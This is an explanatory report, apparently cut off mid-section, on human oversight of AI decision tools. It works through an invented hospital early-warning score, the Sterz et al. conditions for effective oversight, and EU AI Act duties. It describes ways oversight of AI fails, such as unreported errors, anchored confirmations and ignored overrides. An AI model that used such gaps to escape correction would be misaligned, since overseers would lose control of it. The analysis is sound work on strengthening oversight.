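# Can a Competent Human Overseer of AI Do the Job When Colleagues Lack AI Literacy?

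## What does an overseer of an AI system do, and what is AI literacy?

An overseer of an AI system monitors it in use and intervenes when needed, to reduce the risk of harm. Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use AI to help decide who gets treatment, credit, a job interview or a benefit, and they often assign one person to oversee a particular system. A competent overseer has the domain knowledge, system-specific training and authority that the task requires. But overseers rarely work alone. Other people enter the data, pass on the outputs, notice when something looks odd and carry out the decisions, and they may know very little about AI.

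### A hospital team and its early-warning score

As an example, an invented hospital team uses an AI early-warning score, a number that estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate soon. The score can be modelled on a real product, DeepCARS, from the Korean company VUNO. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) is a study of DeepCARS in three South Korean hospitals. The software uses four routine vital signs to estimate the risk that a patient on a general ward will have a cardiac arrest within the next 24 hours. It calculates a new score each time a nurse records one of the four signs, and if the score is 90 or higher, the bedside nurses and the responsible physician see an alert. In the study, nobody was required to respond to the alerts.

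Across 164,761 admissions, and after statistical adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% lower and deaths in hospital 15% lower once the hospitals introduced the score. The study compared outcomes before and after the change, and several of its authors were VUNO employees, so it does not establish how much of the improvement came from the software. The workflow is more relevant to this section than the result.

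In the invented team, the overseer is a nurse specialist. She knows how patients deteriorate, has trained in using this score, and may disregard a score or ask the hospital to suspend the system.

| Who | What they do | What they need from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse specialist (overseer) | Watches scores across the wards and questions those that look wrong | Accurate observations and word of anything odd from the ward nurses; a physician who takes her doubts seriously; notice of software changes from IT; time and backing from management |
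| Ward nurses | Measure and enter vital signs; see the alerts first | Somebody to tell when a score does not fit the patient, and an answer when they call |
| Physician | Examines the patient and decides on treatment | The nurses' description of the patient, and the specialist's view on whether to trust the score |
| Pharmacist | Checks drugs and doses | The physician's reason for a prescription, including whether it rests on the score or on an examination |
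| IT staff | Keep the score running and connected to the patient records | Reports of odd outputs, precise enough to trace, and the specialist's view on which faults endanger patients |
| Management | Pays for the system, sets staffing and rules | A candid account of how often the score goes wrong and how much time it takes to watch it |

Some of these needs are easy to overlook. For instance, the pharmacist knows which patients take a drug that slows the pulse. Such a drug could keep a patient's score low while the patient gets worse, and the specialist may not find out unless the pharmacist mentions it. A pharmacist who doesn't know that the score uses the pulse has no reason to mention it.

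An AI risk score helps a patient only if someone acts on it. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a one-year trial of an AI cardiac-arrest score in which 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of those admissions, just under half. Many of the other 1,497 may not have needed a response, but clinicians had to decide which ones did. According to *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, how clinicians interpret and respond to such alerts is crucial but understudied.

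*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides a workplace that uses AI into two layers. The task layer contains the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer and intervene. In the paper's example, radiologists and emergency clinicians at a hospital use an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift in the AI's performance. The layers describe roles, so one person can belong to both. For example, a radiologist who overrides a wrong output and reports the pattern of errors has both used the tool and overseen it.

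On the invented ward, then, a nurse who tells the specialist that a score looks wrong is contributing to oversight. Gaube and colleagues allow oversight to be spread across many people, but they require it to be deliberate, with tasks explicitly given to each person. If the hospital never told the ward nurses that reporting odd scores was part of their work, the specialist depends on a contribution that nobody has assigned and that Gaube and colleagues might not count as oversight.

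### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that if oversight exists to mitigate risk, an effective overseer must meet four conditions. She must know that a harm threatens and which action would avert it (epistemic access). That action must be open to her (causal power), she must be able to go through with it (self-control), and she must want to (fitting intentions). Langer, Dachselt and colleagues took up the same four conditions in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

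Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation in which one has to decide. Suppose a man's AI warning score jumps to 94. The specialist knows what a 94 means and what usually produces it. She does not know that he was thrashing about while the ward nurse took his pulse, though the nurse could tell her in one sentence. Restlessness can briefly make vital signs look abnormal, and AI warning scores are sensitive to such noise, as *Application of an AI-Based Pediatric Early Warning Score* acknowledges in a study of children in an emergency department.

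Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have enough knowledge to do the job, not perfect knowledge. They insist that understanding a system's input can matter as much as understanding its output, a point missing from the EU AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do. On the ward, the input is whatever the nurses typed. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the right information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Training the specialist improves how she notices and interprets information, but it cannot give her an observation that nobody passed on.

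Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. The amount needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for an AI tool that ranks university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. A "pseudo-option" does not count, such as a stop button that does not work or an action that others in the workplace disregard by default. The nurse specialist can mark the score for bed 12 as unreliable and ask for an examination, but she does not decide on treatment, so her power over what happens to the patient depends on the physician. If the physician reads the score but never reads her note, the note is a pseudo-option.

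Self-control, in Sterz and colleagues' sense, is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. The specialist who reaches the end of a double shift with two hundred patients on her screen may have lost it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, broadens this condition to "agency" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Agency is the ability to override the system when appropriate, and an overseer can lack it simply because she fears the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. Whether she meets this broader condition therefore depends partly on how her managers behave.

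An overseer has fitting intentions when they mean to reduce risk, with due regard for everybody the system affects. Overseers may lack such intentions because of ill will, but also because of their incentives. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 compared tax data with what welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but management set targets for volume, and many employees let notices through without a proper review. A hospital that judged its nurse specialist by how few false alarms she raised would risk the same problem.

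Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence out of the four conditions. A competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which makes her far more likely to meet the conditions but does not guarantee that she will. Langer and colleagues similarly describe training and good organisation as things that make oversight possible but are not oversight themselves. The specialist's position is worrying because she can lose epistemic access when a nurse keeps quiet about the thrashing, and causal power when a physician ignores her note, even though she is as skilled as before.

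Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. By this account, if nobody told an overseer about a problem and she had no way of knowing about it, she was not morally responsible for the harm she failed to prevent, whatever her job title. Their argument draws on philosophy, law and psychology, but they did not test it on overseers at work. They deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague because overseeing a robot and overseeing an admissions tool require different amounts of knowledge and power.

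Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, but the EDPS separates them. Oversight is meaningful when a person takes an active part that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and has the power and position to monitor the system in substance rather than as a formality. It is effective when that involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. The definitions overlap, since both mention better decisions, but oversight meets one without the other often enough for the distinction to be useful. Suppose the specialist reviews the score for bed 12 with care, finds the fault, and gets the physician to disregard the score, but the patient comes to harm anyway because the new instructions never reached the night shift. Her oversight was meaningful because it improved the decision, but it was not effective because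 it did not protect the patient.

### AI literacy, and what it is not

According to *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026), no definition of AI literacy is universally accepted. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) paraphrases the EU AI Act's definition as the skills, knowledge and understanding required to deploy and scrutinise AI responsibly. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (2026) describes the common core in education research as the ability to reflect critically on how AI systems work and on how, or whether, people should use them. To judge an overseer's colleagues, it is enough to define AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks.

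Definitions of AI literacy differ in scope. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) literacy for teaching and learning* (2026) includes knowledge, attitudes and the critical evaluation of AI outputs. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* limits literacy to recognising and applying AI, and treats analysis, critical evaluation and governance as advanced competence. Under this narrower definition, a ward nurse is AI-literate if she understands that the score is a machine's estimate and uses it as intended. The broader definition also requires her to tell when a particular score deserves doubt, which she cannot do without knowing a good deal about sick people. For the ward, a modest middle position works best. An AI-literate nurse knows that the score is a prediction based only on the values somebody entered, that it can be badly wrong about an unusual patient, and that an odd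 result is worth reporting.

Domain expertise is different from AI literacy. Experienced nurses often sense that a patient is deteriorating before the measurements show it, and this skill requires no knowledge of AI. Some hospitals let nurses call a rapid response team, a group that comes to the bedside of deteriorating patients, on worry alone. In *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, patients for whom worry was the only trigger were 57% less likely to be transferred to intensive care. The study attributes this to the nurses' anticipation, but patients with normal vital signs may also have been less ill to begin with.

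Training on one system is narrower than AI literacy and easier to provide. Before the Korean hospitals switched on DeepCARS, all the ward staff learned how to interpret the score, what a high value means clinically and how they might respond. Someone can learn all of that without knowing that an AI system may work worse on patients unlike those it learned from. Experts in a field can also lack training on the tool they use. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country presumably knew their own fields well, but the EDPS cites reports that they often lacked the training to interpret the risk score they use for severe violence between partners.

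Authority is separate too, and courses on AI do not confer it. *AI Literacy* (2026), a critique of four current literacy frameworks, finds that they teach people to operate tools, judge outputs and behave responsibly, but do not substantively cover taking part in governance. Even people with formal authority may not be free to use it. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Employment office advisers had the right to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

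A hospital can easily have staff with only one of these four things. A temporary nurse with twenty years on surgical wards has domain expertise but has never seen the score before tonight. A new care assistant has been trained on the score and can recite the threshold but cannot judge whether a patient looks ill. An analyst in the IT department understands how prediction models fail but cannot read a drug chart and is not allowed to change the system's settings. The finance director has the authority to get the system switched off within days but lacks the other three.

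None of the hospital studies above measured what staff knew about AI, and the work on the four conditions is conceptual, so neither answers the question directly. The question assumes that the nurse specialist has everything a competent overseer should have: she knows the patients' illnesses, she has trained on the score, and on paper she has the authority to intervene. It also assumes that her colleagues are skilled in their own professions. Only their knowledge of AI varies, whether they are ward nurses, the physician, the pharmacist, IT staff or managers. The question is how little they can know before she can no longer find the score's errors and get them corrected in time.

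## What does the law require of the overseer and of everyone else?

The main European law on human oversight of AI is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the ward with the early-warning score were in the EU, the score's manufacturer would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

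Under the Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to somebody competent. It must also make some effort to develop its other staff's AI literacy, but none of them has to reach any particular level. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) loosened the literacy duty in July 2026 and left the competence standard unchanged. These duties are explicit in the texts, but how far the overseer's right to "support" extends to her colleagues is a matter of interpretation. Authorities have not yet had occasion to settle it because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

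### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 mostly binds the provider. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight has to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider must enable the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

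- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

All five concern the overseer and the machine. Article 14 lets the nurse specialist disregard a score of 94, but it does not oblige the physician to read her note or the ward nurse to mention that the patient was thrashing about.

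The reference to foreseeable misuse might still cover how colleagues use the system. A manufacturer can foresee that a hurried nurse who doesn't know how the score works will treat a low number as proof that the patient is well. If that counts as misuse, the oversight measures have to address it.

Article 14(3) offers a more practical route, because it lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A manufacturer could therefore state in its instructions for use that every ward nurse must know how to report an odd score. The hospital would then have to comply, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use high-risk systems according to the instructions. Under this interpretation, which stays close to the text, a manufacturer that has never seen the ward would decide the colleagues' role.

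For a hospital score, medical-device law may replace part of Article 14. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices, if the product's own legislation protects people at least equally well. This power does not cover Article 26, which requires the hospital to appoint a competent overseer, so the manufacturer's design duties might shrink while the hospital's duty remained.

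### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national legislators can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. That exception could cover much of the systems' actual use, since police and border forces are obvious customers.

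According to the recital behind the rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. A recital is an explanatory passage that helps people interpret the binding articles.

This two-person rule is the only part of Article 14 that requires an overseer's colleague to be competent too. If an untrained guard confirms a match from a stadium camera, his confirmation does not count as one of the two. But the rule does not cover the clerk who uploaded the reference photographs or the steward who approaches the man identified. Article 14 sets no minimum number of checkers for a hospital score or a CV-sorting tool.

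### What the deployer owes the overseer

Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The overseer must actually have all four. If a hospital sent its specialist on a good course and she learned nothing, it would have trained her but would struggle to show that she was competent. The Act does not define "necessary", so the level required presumably depends on the system and how much harm it can do.

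One recital describes the required competence as including "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". It covers people who implement the instructions for use as well as those who carry out oversight, a wider group than in Article 26(2). A ward nurse who enters vital signs the way the manufacturer prescribes is arguably implementing the instructions. But recitals cannot create duties that the articles lack, so the nurse specialist can use this one only to argue for how Article 26 should be read.

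Two of the hospital's other duties also depend on colleagues, although the provisions don't mention them. Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That wording suits a batch of records better than a single bad reading, such as the thrashing patient's pulse, which is relevant but misleading. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The hospital will seldom have such a reason if its nurses never report odd scores.

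### What the deployer owes everyone else

Article 4 sets out the duty towards colleagues and covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. Under the original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, providers and deployers had to make sure "to their best extent" that their staff, and others who deal with AI systems on their behalf, knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers must instead take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people. A new sentence clarifies that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

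The change is smaller than it looks, because the words "to their best extent" had already made the original a duty of effort. But that effort had to aim at staff knowing enough. An inspector could have checked whether the ward nurses did and, if not, whether the hospital could reasonably have done more. Now a hospital that ran a sensible course could probably comply even if it admitted that many nurses learned little from it.

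EU legislators explained in the amending regulation's recitals that a stringent duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Yet the new wording applies equally to a large teaching hospital and a bakery with a chatbot. An earlier proposal from November 2025 would have replaced the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

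Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains the new text in a guidance page also titled *AI Literacy*. In its view, organisations should work out who uses which system and with what risks, adapt their measures to those people, and keep records. They do not need standardised training, outside certification or an AI officer. But the agency warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. A nurse's lack of AI literacy could therefore cost a hospital money after an accident, even if the hospital had complied with Article 4.

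In a comment on the provisional agreement of May 2026, the think tank interface similarly argued that the softer duty reduces legal exposure but does not settle what AI literacy means in daily work. It added that organisations with high-risk systems must still maintain human oversight and train the staff who operate those systems.

The two duties also differ in their penalties. Article 99(4) of the Act sets maximum fines for breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 4. National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission, and the penalties for neglecting it depend mostly on each member state's rules.

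The Act therefore requires more of the overseer than of colleagues. The hospital has arguably failed to appoint a competent overseer if the nurse specialist does not know that certain drugs can keep a patient's score low. But it may have met all the Act's requirements even if the pharmacist, who is the one who knows which patients take those drugs, is unaware of this effect.

The wording of the new Article 4 suggests that the weaker standard for colleagues does not lower the standard for the overseer, because its disclaimer begins with "This obligation" and so limits only the duty in Article 4 itself. VDE, a German technology association, reads "competence" in Article 26(2) as competence according to Article 4, though its overview predates the amendment. If that reading were right, a hospital might now only have to support its overseer's competence. The AAI Institute's *Human Oversight* page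 connects the articles more loosely. It reads Article 14 as implicitly requiring that the overseer be able to understand what the oversight tools show and act on it, and links this to AI literacy. On that reading, Article 4 only adds to what an overseer needs.

### From when the duties apply

At the moment the order is the reverse of what one might expect. Article 4 has applied since February 2025, first in its old form and now in its new one, while no deployer yet has to meet the competence standard in Article 26(2). The high-risk duties had a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late. They will now apply from:

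- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment, exams and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would include a hospital score that counts as a medical device and needs a third-party safety assessment.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the model, including units sold later. A private clinic might therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 that the manufacturer first sold in 2027, and never come under Article 26 for it. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

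### Does "necessary support" include colleagues who can cooperate?

"Support" most naturally means time, staff, working tools and managers who back the overseer up. A broader reading would also include colleagues who know enough to help her.

The structure of Article 26(2) makes this reading somewhat more plausible, because it lists competence and training, which are qualities of the overseer herself, alongside support, which has to come from elsewhere. How much support is "necessary" presumably depends on the purpose of oversight, which under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risk. An overseer who never hears about bad readings can do little to reduce risk, however much free time and however many screens she has. Sterz and colleagues would say that she lacks epistemic access.

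Article 26(3) lets the deployer decide how to use its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. The hospital may therefore choose how to make oversight work, but this freedom does not extend to leaving it unworkable.

The objection from Article 4 is harder to answer. EU legislators addressed staff literacy in that article, and in 2026 they expressly declined to require any level of it from any individual. If "necessary support" meant that every ward nurse needed a certain level of AI literacy, Article 26 would bring back for high-risk systems what the legislators had just taken out of Article 4. They could have intended that, since high-risk systems deserve stricter rules, but they would probably have said so explicitly.

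A narrower reading avoids the problem. The overseer needs colleagues to do certain things, such as pass on odd scores, record when a measurement is unreliable and tell her when the software changes. A nurse can do all of this by following simple instructions, without any general understanding of AI. The hospital could also add a form to the patient record for noting whether the patient was restless, or send the specialist round the wards. On this reading, employing colleagues who know little about AI does not in itself breach Article 26(2), but an arrangement under which the overseer cannot learn of errors probably does. This reading seems the most defensible, though it is still an argument from the wording.

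When information reaches the overseer but nobody acts on it, the word "authority" may be more useful than "support". If physicians ignore a specialist's notes by default, she has authority only on paper. A hospital could hardly call that the necessary authority, even if it never formally restricted her.

RTR, the Austrian regulator, advises organisations to adopt an internal AI policy that defines roles and responsibilities and is easy for employees to find and understand. This is general advice on AI strategy, not an interpretation of Article 26, but a hospital that followed it would at least have told the ward nurses whom to call.

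Much will depend on how authorities check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist would see the specialist's certificate and job description but might never notice that no nurse had called her in six months. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could help, and member states must take the guidelines into account when they set penalties.

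### Whom does Article 4 cover?

The duty in Article 4 covers an organisation's "staff and other persons dealing with the operation and use" of AI systems on its behalf. It is unclear whether "dealing with the operation and use" also limits "staff". If it does, the duty covers only people who operate or use the systems; otherwise, it covers every employee.

| Person | If Article 4 covers only people who operate or use the system | If Article 4 covers all staff |
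|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse who enters vital signs and sees the alerts | Covered | Covered |
| Agency nurse doing the same work | Covered | Covered |
| Care assistant who takes a pulse and hands the figure to a nurse | Doubtful | Covered |
| Pharmacist who fills a prescription that rests partly on the score | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Family doctor outside the hospital who reads about the score in a discharge letter | Not covered | Not covered |

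The word "other" favours the narrow reading, since "staff and other persons dealing with" AI systems suggests that the staff deal with them too. The Bundesnetzagentur also leans towards this reading, describing the duty as covering all persons who operate or use AI systems on an organisation's behalf, including contractors and service providers. But the amending regulation's recital refers to the literacy "of their staff and of other persons", and the second "of" slightly separates the two groups. Neither textual point is strong, and a court could go either way.

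Even the narrow reading might cover the care assistant, because "dealing with the operation" of a system is a loose phrase and the score depends on her measurement. The pharmacist is harder to include, because she receives a prescription, perhaps without knowing that an AI system had a part in it.

However, this matters less to the overseer than one might hope. The hospital's measures under Article 4 must take account of people's knowledge and training and of the context in which they use the system, so a five-minute talk could reasonably be enough for a care assistant. Even a hospital that covers every employee need not ensure that any of them learns to recognise a doubtful score.

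### The GDPR on meaningful human review

As it took effect in 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can stay outside this rule by having a human review the decision, but a token review does not count under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Under the same guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

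Like Article 26(2), this standard concerns the reviewer and sets no level of AI knowledge for her colleagues. But the Court of Justice of the EU has considered how lenders use credit scores. In December 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores and passes them to lenders. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If loan clerks who don't understand a score routinely refuse everyone below a certain number, a bank will find it hard to claim that a human made those decisions. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no comparable test of how recipients use an output.

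## How can a colleague's ignorance of AI defeat a competent overseer?

The law requires much of the overseer and little of anyone else, so a hospital can comply with it and still have ward nurses who have no idea how their early-warning score works. However skilled she is, the nurse specialist who oversees the score depends partly on her colleagues for an error to reach her, for her to recognise it, and for somebody to act on what she says.

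Colleagues who don't understand AI can defeat a competent overseer in at least six ways. They can feed the system bad inputs, fail to report oddities, pass on outputs without saying that they came from an AI system, confirm an output only because they saw it too, or ignore an override. If they are managers, they can also give her too little time, access or authority. This list comes from applying the work of Sterz and colleagues and of Gaube and colleagues to the invented ward, so the evidence is indirect. It supports the claim that oversight can fail in these ways, but not any claim about how often it does.

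### Errors that never reach the overseer

Suppose a ward nurse on a busy night doesn't count a patient's breaths and types 16, because 16 is a normal breathing rate. He thinks of the entry as paperwork and doesn't know that the software treats it as a measurement and lowers the patient's risk score. The specialist sees a reassuring score for a woman who is breathing 30 times a minute, and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

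The system may also be unsuitable for a patient even when the numbers are accurate. Suppose the manufacturer's instructions exclude pregnant patients because pregnancy changes what counts as a normal pulse. A woman who is seven months pregnant is admitted with pneumonia, and a clerk who has never seen the instructions finds her a bed on a general ward, where the system scores her like any other patient. In both cases the specialist loses epistemic access, the knowledge she needs about the situation. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Here the pregnancy is in the admission record and the score is on another screen.

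Sometimes a colleague sees the error but doesn't report it. A nurse finds a man grey, sweating and confused, with a score of 12. She calls the physician, who treats him, and nobody tells the specialist. The nurse sees no reason to, since the patient got his care and she never thought much of the score. But the specialist has lost a clue that the score misses patients like him, and the next such patient may have a less experienced nurse who assumes the score reflects something she has missed. Ignorance of AI can therefore keep errors from being reported both when people trust the score too little to bother reporting its mistakes and when they trust it too much to notice them.

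It doesn't help that many people could make the report. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system, they wrote down everyone's role and found a risk that neither of two formally designated overseers would take responsibility. The risk is presumably greater on a ward with a dozen nurses, none of them designated.

AI outputs are harder to spot when nobody marks them as such. Suppose the physician on call one night writes "high risk of arrest, monitor closely" in the notes of a patient he has not examined. He has only put the alert into words, and it doesn't occur to him that this matters. The next morning, the day team and the specialist take the sentence for a physician's opinion. The specialist is trained to be wary of the score, but she has no reason to suspect that her colleague's note merely repeats it. She may even count the same evidence twice, because the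 note and the score agree. Again she lacks epistemic access, this time because she holds a false belief about where her information came from. A number at least looks computer-generated, but she would lose even that hint if the hospital let a chatbot draft its handover notes.

### Agreement that proves nothing

Suppose the specialist doubts a score of 94 and rings the ward to ask whether the patient looks that ill. The nurse, who has already seen the alert, says yes. Her answer would have been useful evidence if she had formed her view before the alert appeared.

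Sterz and colleagues illustrate this effect, known as anchoring, with a judge who sees a defendant's computer-generated risk of reoffending. A high figure makes the judge more likely to find the defendant dangerous, because people notice information that fits the anchor. Similarly, the nurse on the telephone remembers that the patient was pale but forgets that he ate his lunch. Anchoring can affect experts too, but a nurse who has never heard of it is less likely to mention having seen the score before looking at the patient.

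Suppose, using invented numbers, that the specialist thinks the score of 94 is equally likely to be right or wrong. A nurse who judges independently agrees with 80% of correct high scores and 20% of incorrect ones, so her "yes" raises the probability that the score is right from 50% to 80%. An anchored nurse agrees with 95% of the correct ones and 85% of the incorrect ones, so her "yes" raises it only to 53%, and a second anchored nurse would bring it to 56% at best. The specialist can't tell the two kinds of "yes" apart over the telephone, and if she takes an anchored answer for an independent one, she will drop a justified doubt.

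### When somebody else has to act

Colleagues can make even a correct override ineffective. A note that nobody reads is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, but colleagues can also resist an override they have read. The physician sees "score unreliable" next to a 94 and trusts software that learned from many thousands of patients over what he takes for a nurse's hunch. If he knew how such systems fail, he would realise that this training doesn't help when the pulse reading is wrong. Or an IT technician notices that somebody has disabled the score for bed 12, assumes it is a fault and switches it back on. Either way, the specialist loses causal power, the ability to make a difference.

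The physician's ignorance of AI matters because he can't tell a good override from a bad one, so he relies on rank or on whichever source looks more scientific. Even if he knew a great deal about AI, he might still not take advice from a nurse. He may also be right to reject an override, since overseers make mistakes too.

Managers can damage all four conditions at once. Imagine a director who thinks of the score as a finished product that needs little monitoring. He sees little reason to pay for oversight, so he adds it to the specialist's full clinical shift, and she does it exhausted (self-control). He won't pay for access to the raw vital signs (epistemic access), and he lets only the IT department suspend the system (causal power). He also wants a written report for every override, which weakens her intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report,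 and fears that she can't explain herself well, may let an output stand.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective paper on hidden risks in AI systems, describes the result: someone can be formally "in the loop" and still lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to oversee anything. Under organisational pressure, according to the paper, review can turn into confirmation. A manager's ignorance also affects more patients than a nurse's, because the director's decisions affect every patient with a score, while the nurse who invents a breathing rate affects only one.

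### How much does each failure cost?

A simple calculation helps to compare these failures. The reporting rate is the share of the system's errors that reach the overseer, by whatever means. The detection rate is the share of those that she recognises. The carry-through rate is the share of recognised errors that somebody in fact corrects. Then:

share of errors corrected = reporting × detection × carry-through

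Suppose the score is badly wrong about 100 patients. Of these errors, 50 (50%) reach the specialist, she recognises 45 of those (90%), and her colleagues correct 36 of the ones she recognises (80%). The other 64 errors remain uncorrected, even though the specialist is very good at her job.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Reporting | Detection | Carry-through | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
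| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| The specialist recognises every error she hears about | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Colleagues carry out every override | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Colleagues report nearly every error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| The specialist also checks a random 30% of cases | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.47 |

The best training for the specialist would raise the share of errors corrected by four percentage points, while better reporting would raise it by 29. That share cannot exceed the lowest of the three rates, so if half the errors never reach the specialist, she can get at most half of all errors corrected, however good she and the physicians are.

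Bad inputs, silence and unmarked outputs reduce the reporting rate. False confirmation reduces detection, and ignored overrides reduce carry-through. A manager who doesn't understand AI can reduce reporting, detection and carry-through.

Random checks let the specialist find some of the errors her colleagues don't report. If they report half of all errors and she checks 30% of cases, the chance that she misses an error is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so she learns of 65% of errors. With 200 patients a day, a 30% sample is 60 patients, which takes five hours at five minutes each. To learn of as many errors as she would from colleagues who reported 90% of them, she would have to check 80% of cases, or 160 patients a day, which takes more than 13 hours.

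Multiplying the rates is sound as long as each one counts only the errors that got through the previous step. Changing one rate and assuming the others stay the same is riskier. If nurses report far more often, many of their calls will be false alarms, and a tired specialist will start to miss real errors. But the extra reports would still do some good unless her detection rate fell from 0.9 to 0.5. More reporting could also raise another rate, because nurses who get used to calling her may become more willing to carry out her overrides.

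Random checks probably help less than the table shows. Errors that nobody reported may be the subtle ones, and she might recognise only 60% of those, which would lower the total from 0.47 to 0.43. Some errors also can't be seen on a screen. If she checks the record of the woman whose nurse made up a breathing rate, she will see a normal rate of 16. To find the error, she would have to count the woman's breaths at the bedside.

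The formula also counts all errors as equally harmful and leaves out the harm from mistaken overrides. It ignores delay, although a correction that arrives after the cardiac arrest is too late to prevent it. It also counts only corrections made through the overseer, so more patients may escape harm than the 36% implies. The nurse who called a physician for the grey, sweating man, for example, protected him without the specialist's help. This last omission is important in a hospital full of good clinicians, but it matters less where colleagues can't judge the case independently, as with a clerk who processes benefit claims from a list.

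### Do colleagues only need to know whom to call?

Even if colleagues matter this much, they may not need to know much about AI. People in groups divide knowledge among themselves, and each remembers who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory. Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function* quotes him as saying, "You just have to remember who knows it." A ward nurse doesn't need to understand drug interactions, because the hospital has a pharmacist. Perhaps she doesn't need to understand the score either, as long as she knows to call the specialist.

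*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) compares such a group to separate computers that each keep a directory of what the others store. People work out who knows what by agreeing on who looks after what, noticing who has had access to information, and judging who is more expert. Someone who knows they know nothing about a subject will rate almost anyone else as more expert. This is encouraging for the ward, because a nurse who knows she doesn't understand the score has good reason to call someone who does.

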